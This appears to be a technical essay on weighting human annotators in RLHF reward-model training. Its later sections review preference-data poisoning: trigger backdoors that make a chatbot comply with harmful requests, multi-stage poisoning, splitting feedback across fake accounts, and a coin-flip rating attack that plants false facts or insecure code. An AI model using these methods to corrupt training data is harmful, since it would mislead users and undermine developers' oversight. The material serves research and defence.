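A developer can use these weights in a reward model by multiplying the loss on each comparison by 1 / (n_i + k). A more elaborate version learns a shared score plus an adjustment for each annotator, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments near zero unless there is a lot of evidence for them. A prolific annotator's habits then mostly affect that annotator's adjustment, and the developer trains the chatbot using only the shared score.

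Random-effects weights still depend a little on how many judgments each person made, so if those counts are informative, the estimate differs slightly from the average over people (41.8% versus 41.2%).

### The same weights in medical statistics

Medical statisticians developed weighting by 1/n_i to deal with informative cluster size, as in the dental study. In 2001, Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed within-cluster resampling. The analyst draws one random observation from each cluster (one tooth per patient), fits the model to that sample, repeats this many times and averages the results. In 2003, Williamson, Datta and Satten showed that in large samples a single fit gives the same answer if each observation is weighted by one divided by the size of its cluster. In a reward model, the clusters are annotators, so this is per-person weighting.

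As the resampling version shows, the weighted result describes a randomly chosen person judging a random one of their own comparisons. Reweighting people therefore also reweights subjects. In the earlier example, contract law falls from 7% of the total weight to 0.4%. A developer who wants to keep the mix of subjects can apply the weights within each subject and hold each subject's total weight constant.

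### Weights in a training batch

Developers can apply the weights to training batches in two ways. In the first, they draw batches as usual and multiply each comparison's loss by its weight, scaled so that the weights average 1 over the dataset. At α = 1 in the example, a batch of 64 still contains about 27 comparisons from the prolific annotator, each with a weight of 0.06, and 37 from the others, each with a weight of 1.7, so much of the computation is spent on comparisons that barely affect the model.

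The second method changes how often each comparison appears. The training program picks an annotator with probability proportional to n_i^(1−α), then one of that annotator's comparisons at random. At α = 1, the prolific annotator supplies only one or two of the 64. On average, both methods update the model in the same direction. The second makes better use of each batch, but it repeats occasional annotators' comparisons. In the dataset with 900 one-time voters, each of their votes would appear about 11 times for every 10,900 comparisons drawn, and a large model could memorise them.

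With the first method, the developer should not rescale the weights separately within each batch. A small batch containing only the prolific annotator's comparisons would then have as much effect as any other batch, which would partly undo the correction. The counts should also come from the final training set, after any filtering.

### Weighting by reliability

The opposing policy gives more weight to people who judge well. Its best-known method, published by the statisticians Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates annotators' error rates when the right answers are unknown. It starts from the majority answer to each item, estimates how often each annotator departs from those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the accurate annotators, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. If there are two options and both kinds of mistake are equally likely, each vote from an annotator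 with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). Someone who is right 90% of the time then counts 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time.

Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, extends this idea to the Bradley–Terry model. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula as

P(A preferred to B by worker s) = β_s × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − β_s) × sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

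In Crowd-BT, a worker with β_s = 1 follows the shared scores, one with β_s = 0.5 clicks at random, and one with β_s = 0 reverses them. The method needs a set of questions with known answers to start. To avoid needing these, Shejole and colleagues model the probability that a worker prefers A to B as sigmoid(β_s × (r(A) − r(B))), with β_s now between −1 and 1, and estimate the scores and competences together. They call workers with negative values "adversarial". In their experiments, this method outperformed several others when many workers were spammers.

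In the model of attentive users by Cai and Li, if careful judges prefer the stronger of the two models in a share μ of cases, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

A test of this method used 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Training on only the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the chatbot's win rate over its starting version by one to six percentage points, compared with training on everyone. When the two answers came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5, the win rate was 59% with or without filtering, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have given 67%.

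In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each comparison, rather than each annotator, a reliability between 0 and 1. They train a model normally, find the comparisons it strongly contradicts, reduce the weight of those comparisons or reverse them, and train again. In a language-model experiment, the win rate did not fall as they increased the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30%.

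They also proved a limit on this approach. If a label is equally likely to be genuine or flipped, even a test that uses the true reward gap d would misclassify it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)). That is 5% for a gap of 3 but 39% for a gap of 0.465. A single comparison between two similar answers therefore provides very little evidence of whether its label is genuine. Grouping comparisons by annotator identifier provides more evidence, but only about people who have judged many of them.

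All of these methods are reasonable protection against random clicking. They have a harder time with people who click carefully and want something different.

### Whether agreement reinforces the dominant group

Many reliability scores rest on agreement. *ActiveLab* (2023), for instance, bases an annotator's weight on how often they agree with others who labelled the same examples. A short calculation shows what this does to a difference in taste. If annotator j prefers A in a share p_j of cases, and A wins a share P of the pooled comparisons, then the probability that j agrees with a comparison drawn at random from the pool is

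Agreement = 1/2 + 2 × (p_j − 1/2) × (P − 1/2)

Annotators' agreement scores are above 50% if they share the pool's overall preference and below 50% if they have the opposite one. If per-comparison weighting has already let one group determine that overall preference, agreement scores make that group look reliable and everyone else look careless.

In the example, P is 61.4%, the prolific annotator scores 59%, and each of the forty others scores 48%. A filter that removes anyone who does no better than chance would remove all forty and leave only the prolific annotator's comparisons, 90% of which favour A.

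Leaving out a person's own comparisons when scoring them corrects this case. The prolific annotator then agrees with the rest only 42% of the time, less than anyone else does. Leaving them out doesn't help against a large group, because its members still raise each other's scores. Suppose that a vendor's annotators supply 30% of the data and choose long answers 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses them 40% of the time. Long answers win 55% of the pooled comparisons. The vendor's annotators score 54% and the others 49%, so the minority looks more reliable simply because its members agree with each other more often.

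Estimating scores and competences together has the same weakness in a more extreme form. With only one pair of answers, the formula of Shejole and colleagues can fit all 41 annotators exactly. In one solution, the reward gap is 2.20 in favour of A, the prolific annotator has a competence of 1 and each of the others has −0.18. The formula fits equally well with every sign reversed, so that B is ahead by 2.20 and the prolific annotator is the adversary. Starting from the ordinary per-comparison fit leads to the first solution, while a prior that each person is competent would favour the second. Either way, the prolific annotator determines the size of the gap, which is far larger than the 0.465 from ordinary training.

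Real datasets contain many pairs, and people who disagree about length usually agree that a correct answer beats a wrong one, so their estimated competences would all be positive and the effect would be milder. But the basic ambiguity remains. Luo and colleagues note that their objective does not change if every label is reversed and every weight w is replaced by 1 − w, and that starting from the ordinary fit leads to the solution that keeps the original labels. Their method relies on most comparisons being reliable. In the example, ordinary training prefers A, so the comparisons at risk of losing weight are the 270 that B won, and 240 of those come from the forty ordinary annotators.

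The attentiveness model starts from a known gap in quality between two models, which is safer because that gap doesn't depend on who voted most. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts estimate μ from a few dozen examples. If a developer estimated it from the pooled votes instead, the attentiveness model would again classify all forty ordinary annotators in the example as inattentive. Even with a good estimate of μ, it cannot distinguish a careful user with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Someone with μ = 0.6 and full attentiveness picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does someone with μ = 1 and an attentiveness of 0.2. The simulation couldn't show whether this harms people with unusual tastes, because a single reward model supplied every careful judgment.

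Whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers is a better test of care than whether they agree with others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score based on whether they give the same answer later or when the question is framed differently, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps full weight. However, the score also favours people with strong preferences. If each repeated answer in the example were an independent draw, the prolific annotator would repeat their own choice 82% of the time and the others 52% of the time. Multiplying by these scores would move the share preferring A from 61.4% to 67.1% under per-comparison weighting, but only from 41.2% to 41.9% under per-person weighting. It is therefore better to equalise the counts first and then adjust modestly for reliability.

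Reliability scores also need enough data. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) suggests that when few people label each item, the estimated weights are so imprecise that they tend to favour random workers over the best ones, and weighting annotators can do worse than treating them equally. Many preference datasets have only one judgment per pair.

### When equal weight is right

The choice between the two policies depends on why the developer uses human annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for them. In the first, annotators extend the designer's own judgment to cases the designer has no time to review. In the second, they provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have authority because of whom they represent, so their decision gives the designer a reason to act whether or not it is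 correct.

Coyne uses these roles to assess how developers select, instruct and check annotators and combine their answers. The roles also indicate how much weight a prolific annotator should get. The examples in the table are Coyne's, and the last column applies the distinction to comparison counts.

| Role | Example | Suitable weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | By how accurately people apply the designer's policy |
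| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | By expertise or tested accuracy |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Equal weight per person, in a representative sample |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Equal weight per person, in a randomly chosen and representative sample |

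In the first two rows, a high count is harmless if the person is accurate, and a developer who gives the best annotator less weight loses information. In the last two, a person's count should not affect their influence. A resident who fills in a survey 300 times is still one resident, and working longer hours doesn't give an annotator more authority over a chatbot's political answers.

Equal weight is not sufficient in those last two rows. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority, and that a group gains authority only if it is representative of the population and the designer agrees to be bound by it. Weighting WebGPT's 56 contractors equally would not turn them into such a group. Coyne also notes that evidence and authority may both be reasons to give more than equal weight to a minority whose preferences differ sharply from the majority's.

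Problems arise when a developer mixes the roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's early project as evidence. Removing people who disagree with the designers makes sense for extension, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to learn what a population thinks. Reliability weights based on agreement also reduce the influence of people who disagree, though less visibly.

A dataset usually contains several kinds of question, so Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each. To follow this advice, a developer could weight factual comparisons by expertise and contested ones by person, then train a reward model on each set.

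### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Every method of weighting people requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume that each type of user has their own reward for each answer. They prove that no method can use anonymous comparisons to learn how answers rank by average reward across users, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version of this for two answers and two types of user who always choose the answer they prefer. The 2025 proof covers any preference model in which choice probabilities vary smoothly with the rewards.

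Two populations can produce identical anonymous data even when the right ranking differs between them. Suppose everyone in one population has a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of A and so chooses A 60% of the time. In the other, three quarters of people have a gap of 1.39 and choose A 80% of the time, while the remaining quarter have a gap of −6 and almost never choose it. A again wins 60% of comparisons, but the average gap is −0.46 instead of +0.41, so B should rank higher.

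Per-person weighting doesn't solve this problem. It changes how often each person counts but doesn't measure how strongly they feel, so it also gives 60% in both populations. The annotator identifier does help, because if the same person judges the pair twice, both choices favour A 36% of the time in the first population and 48% in the second. To improve direct preference optimisation, Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same annotator to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, and correct the predicted probabilities accordingly. This requires knowing only that two labels came from the same annotator, with no demographic details. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the model closer to the best policy.

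Exact learning becomes possible when every pair has a label from every type of user, but it can require discarding data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and reaches the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They tried one such loss on Anthropic's prompts and replies, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. The reward model's ranking matched the average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. A more practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the scores, which avoids discarding data but takes more computation and storage.

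The same paper treats equal weight as the natural default and says that weighting people unequally "requires strong justifications". It allows exceptions, such as giving more weight to disadvantaged people.

### Inferring population shares

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that seems not to need annotator identifiers. Its goal, called population-proportional alignment, is for a chatbot to give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. The method estimates how often that is from pooled comparisons alone.

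The estimate is an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first. Anyone whose favourite answer is A will choose A over every alternative, so the share who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest win rate against any alternative. The method calculates this limit for every answer and makes the chatbot produce answers in proportion to the limits. Kim and colleagues state that the exact shares can't be recovered, because different populations can produce the same comparisons.

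In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF always recommended the same film, so groups with a different favourite never had it recommended. The new method recommended each film with a probability at least 0.49 times the share of people who ranked it first. However, its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for standard RLHF.

The method assumes that each comparison comes from a person drawn at random from the population, and the films experiment generated its 100,000 comparisons that way. When some annotators are prolific, the method recovers a population in which each person counts in proportion to the number of comparisons they made. In the earlier example with three answers, the prolific annotator ranks them A, C, B and the other forty rank them B, A, C. A's lowest win rate is 43%, B's is 57% and C's is 0%, so the chatbot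 would produce A 43% of the time and B 57%. That is better for the majority than ordinary training, which puts A first, but only one person in 41, or 2.4%, ranks A first.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a group making up a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite answer's probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting its preferences. For a group of 10%, the limit is 55%. But if people may judge as often as they like, w is the group's share of comparisons, which the group can increase by judging more.

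### Has anyone compared the two weightings?

No published experiment appears to have trained the same reward model on the same data twice, giving each comparison equal weight in one run and each annotator equal weight in the other. The closest experiments change something else.

*Diverging Preferences* trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. This comparison tests whether to keep disagreement about a pair. In both versions, annotators who labelled more pairs still had more influence.

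In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with and without weights on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena. They learned the weights by calculating how a small change in each example's weight would affect performance on a separate target set. With science, maths and coding questions as the target, the weighted model's loss on unseen questions was 15% lower. But the method weights individual examples rather than annotators, and it favours whatever helps on the target set. If a few prolific annotators supplied that set, the weights would favour training examples that match those annotators' preferences.

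The missing experiment is hard to run on public data. PRISM and Community Alignment identify their annotators, but those annotators contributed such similar amounts that the two weightings would produce nearly the same model. A researcher could create an imbalance by keeping every comparison from a few of Community Alignment's annotators and only a handful from each of the others. Training on that sample with each weighting, then testing on people left out of the sample, would measure how much of the distortion per-person weighting removes from a real reward model.

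## Over-representation compared with data poisoning

The prolific annotator in the example with 41 annotators is honest and has unusual preferences. A data poisoner can produce the same result deliberately, but can also choose which comparisons to corrupt, favour the same side every time, adapt to defences and hide.

### The same term in the loss

The forty ordinary annotators supplied 400 comparisons, and A won 40% of them. If a newcomer adds n comparisons and favours A in a share q of these, the derivative of the loss becomes

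dLoss/dg = [400 / (400 + n)] × (sigmoid(g) − 0.4) + [n / (400 + n)] × (sigmoid(g) − q)

The second term is the newcomer's entire contribution, and nothing in it reflects why they favoured A. A was 40 wins short of half, so the result is a tie when

n = 40 / (q − 0.5)

and any more comparisons put A ahead.

| Who adds the comparisons | Share favouring A | Number that produces a tie | Reward gap after 100 |
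|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | 100% | 80 | +0.08 |
| Honest annotator with a strong preference | 90% | 100 | 0 |
| Honest annotator with a mild preference | 60% | 400 | −0.24 |
| Someone who clicks at random | 50% | None | −0.32 |

The reward gap was −0.41 before anyone added to the data. On a single pair of answers, it matters little whether the annotator is malicious, because an honest annotator with a strong preference needs only a quarter more comparisons than a poisoner to reverse the majority's preference. Random clicking weakens that preference but never reverses it on average. Even 400 random comparisons would raise A's share only to 45%.

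Someone who can change existing labels needs fewer, because each flip takes a win from B and gives it to A. Forty flips, a tenth of the data, produce a tie. Random flips again only weaken the result. If a share e of all labels flips at random, A's share changes from p to

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

which stays on the same side of 50% as long as e is below one half.

### Random label swaps

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's preference dataset and trained two reward models on the results, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The formula above gives similar figures, 25% for a pair that divides people almost evenly and about 19% for a pair on which 90% agree.

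The usual accuracy test barely detects this damage, because a smaller gap can still have the right sign. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the damage did affect which answers the reward models chose when Wu used them to pick the best of up to 64. With half the labels reversed, the selected answers were no better than random picks, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the damaged model scored its selections higher as the number of candidates grew.

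Random errors can also bias a reward model in a particular direction. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A careless prolific annotator could therefore make a reward model favour long answers even if the annotator has no preference for them.

### Choosing which comparisons to corrupt

An honest annotator usually judges whatever pairs they are given, while a poisoner can look for the pairs with the most effect. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied this choice for direct preference optimisation (DPO). They assumed a simple model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, so flipping one label shifts the gradient of the loss by an amount that stays fixed throughout training. The same is true of a reward model that scores answers this way.

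An attacker who wants a particular result must therefore find flips whose shifts add up to the required total. Finding such a set is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of flips from the size of the total. In the example, each flip shifts the derivative of the summed loss by 1 and a tie requires a shift of 40, so the attacker needs 40 flips.

It is less clear which labels matter most in a large neural network. When Wu reversed 30% of labels, choosing the closest pairs nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, whereas choosing the clearest pairs left it largely intact. A weighted sum of features would be expected to show the opposite, because flipping a label has more effect when the two answers differ more. Wu suggests that close pairs account for a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns.

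Carefully selecting which labels to flip can make very small attacks work. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on how reward models represent safety, cites an attack that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels.

### Backdoors and other narrow targets

Attackers in early poisoning experiments had narrower goals than changing a general preference. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a malicious annotator in Anthropic's early project. They reversed harmlessness judgments on prompts containing a secret trigger, so that a chatbot would behave safely unless the trigger appeared. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added comparisons in which the preferred answer praised or criticised a chosen company or group.

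A later experiment, in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), used DPO with comparisons that rewarded a negative attitude towards AI.

| Experiment | Share of comparisons corrupted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 0.5% | Accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 75% to 44% |
| Rando and Tramèr, finished chatbot | About 5% | The backdoor survived reinforcement learning |
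| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | 1% | The reward model ranked the poisoner's answer above the original winner in 90% of pairs, up from 65% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | 4.6% | The same figure rose from 22% to 88% |
| *BenchDoor Attacks*, DPO | 10% | The attack succeeded in 30% of tests on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model |

Most of these shares are well below the 17% of the data (80 comparisons out of 480) that a poisoner needs for a tie in the example. Narrow attacks can be this small because nobody else judges prompts that contain the trigger. As when the pool's only lawyer judges answers about contract law, per-person weighting does little to change the result.

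A developer can find the lawyer by counting comparisons per person within each subject, but would not know to count prompts that contain a secret trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests don't help find the poisoning either. Rando and Tramèr's reward models remained as accurate on normal prompts even when 10% of the data was poisoned, and Baumgärtner and colleagues' models scored about 72% on ordinary comparisons with or without the poisoned data. By contrast, an honest annotator's habits affect ordinary prompts, so a test on people left out of training may reveal them.

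Developers also cannot rely on annotators to notice that someone has tampered with their choices. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the person's choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps.

Corrupting a reward model doesn't always corrupt the chatbot trained with it. Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as much poisoned data to affect the finished chatbot as to damage the reward model, partly because an attacker can't choose or label the replies generated during reinforcement learning. In the 2026 DPO experiment, both models learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this had a limited effect on their answers to new prompts.

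### Poisoning more than one training stage

Chatbots usually learn from demonstrations before they learn from comparisons, and the same people may supply both, as WebGPT's contractors did. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that corrupt both stages. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 demonstrations, 4,500 of which showed refusals of harmful requests. They then trained the models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The attacker again wanted a backdoor that would make the chatbot comply with harmful requests.

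Corrupting 2% of the refusal demonstrations created a backdoor that at first succeeded more than 90% of the time, but training on clean comparisons reduced this to almost zero. Corrupting the comparisons as well kept the backdoor working. In a DPO experiment on the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of comparisons gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 1% of comparisons and 0.5% of refusals gave 100%.

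Sanderson and colleagues say both attacks have a total budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is about 23 demonstrations, while half a percent of the comparisons is roughly 200. The combined attack therefore used less poisoned data and still worked better.

When the researchers used a reward model and reinforcement learning instead of DPO, corrupting 5% of comparisons had almost no effect on its own, but it produced a working backdoor in the larger models when combined with corrupted demonstrations. This raises some doubt about the 5% figure from 2023, because Rando and Tramèr also used their poisoned data in the demonstration stage. They say the attack works without poisoning that stage.

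Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who used different triggers and didn't know about each other. With DPO, each trigger had its own effect, and when a prompt contained both, the one from the later stage dominated. With reinforcement learning, neither had much effect. The strongest attacks used the same trigger in both stages. Honest annotators could be similarly consistent across stages without planning to be, since someone who writes long demonstrations may also prefer long ones when comparing answers.

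### A fixed number or a fixed share

An attack that needs a fixed share of the data gets harder as datasets grow, while one that needs a fixed number of examples does not. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

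That finding doesn't cover preference data, because the experiments tested only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example responses. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on poisoning preference data had not examined how the mix of clean and poisoned examples affects the attack's success. Rando and Tramèr tested several shares of poisoned data, but on one dataset, so the number of poisoned comparisons rose with the share.

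To change a general preference, a poisoner needs a certain share of the data. If the example had 4,000 comparisons instead of 400, with A still winning 40%, a tie would take 800 added comparisons instead of 80. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Nika and others that the number of added comparisons needed to mislead training on a fixed preference dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

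A backdoor could more plausibly work with a fixed number of poisoned comparisons as the dataset grows, because the new clean comparisons don't contain the trigger and so don't contradict the poisoned ones. Rando and Tramèr damaged their reward models with only 212 poisoned comparisons. To find out whether 212 would be enough in a much larger dataset, researchers would have to keep that number constant while adding clean comparisons.

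### Poisoned data and arbitrary gradients

A poisoner can also respond to the developer's defences. Per-person weighting reduces an honest prolific annotator's influence, but a poisoner can get around it by spreading the same comparisons over several accounts. If the developer removes people who often disagree with the majority, a poisoner can vote with the majority on everything except the target. A defence that works against one fixed attack may therefore fail against someone who knows about it, so security researchers try to establish the most harm any participant could do.

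Much of this research concerns federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only gradients to a central server. A malicious participant can send any gradient and adjust it at every step as the model changes. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that supplying bad data once is equally powerful under certain conditions, although it seems much less dangerous.

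A gradient attack can always reproduce a data poisoning attack, because a participant can send the gradients that the poisoned dataset would produce. The proof of the converse has two steps. First, if the malicious gradients converge, they end up close to what a participant with some fixed personal model would send. Second, a participant who supplies enough data consistent with that personal model can make the learning algorithm attribute the model to them. The attacker can therefore bring the common model as close as they like to the one that the gradient attack produces.

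The theorem applies to systems that learn a personal model for each participant and a common model for everyone, with a penalty that keeps the personal models close to the common one. It has these conditions:

- Each participant's loss is convex, so it has no false minima in which training could get stuck.
- The size of the training steps is constant, and the malicious gradients converge.
- The algorithm recovers a participant's preferred model if that person supplies enough honest data.

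Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression can meet the last condition. A Bradley–Terry model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features is a form of logistic regression, so the result could apply to a simple reward model with an adjustment for each annotator. Deep neural networks generally don't meet this condition. For them, the theory covers at most the final layer, with the other layers fixed, and only if the attacker can produce data with whatever internal representation the attack requires.

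The proof also assumes that the attacker can supply unlimited data, so the equivalence may not hold if a developer caps how many comparisons each person can submit. Where it does hold, limits on defences against malicious gradients also apply to defences against poisoned data.

### How honest disagreement limits any defence

The most important of these limits comes from disagreement among honest people. In a simple example, 100 annotators judge the same pair equally often. Ninety always prefer B and ten always prefer A. The developer knows that ten of the 100 are poisoners but not which ten.

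The ten who prefer A could be the poisoners, in which case no honest annotator prefers A. Or the poisoners could be among the 90 who prefer B, in which case 10 of the 90 honest annotators, or 11.1%, prefer A. The data are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same answer. The best compromise is 5.6%, which is wrong by 5.6 percentage points either way. More comparisons from the same people would not reduce this error.

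El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, use this argument to prove a general limit. If f of N participants are malicious and the honest ones may differ by up to D, no method can guarantee an error smaller than

[f / (N − f)] × D / 2

In the example, f / (N − f) is 10/90 and D is 100 points, which gives a limit of 5.6 points. If honest people's preference rates could differ by only 20 points, the limit would fall to 1.1 points.

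Farhadkhani and colleagues state a stricter version for methods that recover the right answer whenever all honest participants agree. In the example, such a method would have to answer 0% in case the ten are poisoners, so it would be wrong by the full 11.1 points if they are honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues also show that no method can give this kind of guarantee if at least half the participants are malicious.

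An honest majority is enough for secure training if honest people all have the same preferences and supply enough data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this scenario is unrealistic for large AI models, whose users write and judge in very different ways. They calculate that, in the worst case, one malicious user in a thousand could cause an enormous error in a model with a trillion parameters. The error is measured as a distance between parameters, and the resulting change in behaviour may be much smaller. Poisoning is easier to defend against on questions with an agreed answer, such as whether a calculation is correct, than on matters of taste or politics.

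### Defences that also remove honest minorities

Many defences discard comparisons that don't fit the rest. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, use one called trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits a reward model while leaving out the comparisons that match it worst. They prove that the method limits the damage even if an attacker changes a share of the data arbitrarily. But the proof assumes that the uncorrupted judgments about each agent follow a single Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't cover data from groups of annotators with different preferences.

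On a single pair of answers, such a method always removes judgments in favour of the answer with fewer wins. With the original 400 comparisons and no attack, discarding the worst-fitting 10% would remove 40 wins for A and reduce its share from 40% to 33%. If a poisoner had added 100 comparisons in favour of A, A would have 52% of the wins. The same method would then remove 50 wins for B and raise A's share to 58%, which would help the attacker. A real reward model is trained on many pairs, which makes it easier to distinguish a strange label from an unpopular opinion, but the comparisons contain no direct evidence of why someone disagreed.

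Filters based on agreement between annotators have the same problem. So do filters that remove labels that conflict with the scores of several reward models, if those models were trained on the same majority's labels. Farhadkhani and colleagues say that ignoring someone's data as an outlier may be unethical, because it can amount to rejecting a minority's views. But a poisoner can always claim to hold such a view sincerely.

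Other defences don't depend on what people prefer. Baumgärtner and colleagues could not reliably detect their poisoned comparisons, but they found that training the reward model and the language model on separate data made the attack less effective. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another judge the replies. This would make it harder to plant a trigger and would also stop honest prolific annotators from choosing the subjects they judge. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors, by an amount that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into training.

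These measures leave honest minorities in the dataset, but they work mainly against narrow attacks. If a poisoner consistently votes for long answers, their comparisons look exactly like those of someone who sincerely prefers long answers. The developer can limit either person's influence, but can't tell from the comparisons which one is honest.

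## Fake accounts in public feedback channels

Per-person weighting gives every account the same weight, so it works only if each account belongs to a different person. A company can be fairly sure of this for contractors it has interviewed and pays. On a public website or in a chatbot with millions of users, the company may know only an account name or network address, and one person can easily have several of either.

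### Splitting one annotator into many accounts

Suppose the prolific annotator in the example with 41 annotators divides the same 300 comparisons equally among k accounts. Under per-person weighting,

Share preferring A = (0.9 × k + 0.4 × 40) / (k + 40)

With one account this is 41.2%, as before. Ten accounts are enough for a tie.

| Accounts | Comparisons per account | Per-person weighting | α = 0.5 | Cap of 30 |
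|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 41.2% | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 50.0% | 55.1% | 61.4% |
| 30 | 10 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| 300 | 1 | 84.1% | 75.2% | 61.4% |

If the annotator uses 30 accounts, everyone appears to have made 10 comparisons, so per-person weighting gives the same 61.4% as no correction. With 300 accounts, the result is 84.1%, a reward gap of 1.67 in favour of A, so the correction makes the problem much worse even though the annotator has done no more work.

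A per-account cap is less vulnerable to annotators splitting their comparisons across several accounts. It never raises a comparison's weight above 1, so splitting can only undo the cap's reduction. Weighting every comparison equally is the only count-based rule that splitting doesn't affect, because two accounts with a and b comparisons always weigh as much together as one account with a + b only if weight is proportional to the count. Any rule that gives prolific annotators less than proportional weight therefore lets them gain weight by opening more accounts.

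The developer could ignore accounts with few comparisons. A minimum of 10 would limit the annotator to 30 useful accounts. But on a public site this would also remove many ordinary visitors. On 3D Arena, for example, about 62% of users cast 10 votes or fewer.

Measures of concentration don't detect this splitting either. Spreading feedback across 300 accounts raises the effective number of annotators from 5.2 to 114 before any reweighting, which makes the dataset look far more diverse than it is.

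### One user's ratings

A person may not need many accounts. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could change a language model for everyone else using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The user can't write the model's answers, so they have to get the model to produce a false statement itself.

The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give one of two replies. One reply might say that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and the other might say that no such species is recognised. The attacker then upvotes the false reply and downvotes the true one. The coin flip matters because an attacker can't reward a reply that the model never gives, and training changes little if the model already gives it every time.

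Hillel and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public dataset that represented ordinary users' feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with KTO, a method that learns directly from single ratings instead of comparisons. Then they asked the model about wags without mentioning a coin. When it had to choose between the two statements, it chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. This rose to 65% when the attacker had also added the question "What is a Wag?" to each prompt.

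The false claim rarely came up when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, the model went back to what it had known before. The claim appeared only when the attacker supplied half of a 10,000-example dataset, and then in 16% of answers. An attack on computer code worked better. With the original 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a check on a website's security certificate in 60% of the programs it wrote. The researchers suspect that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

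Adding more honest feedback did not help much. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with about 10,000 ordinary ones, up from 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which is to be expected when the target is so narrow.

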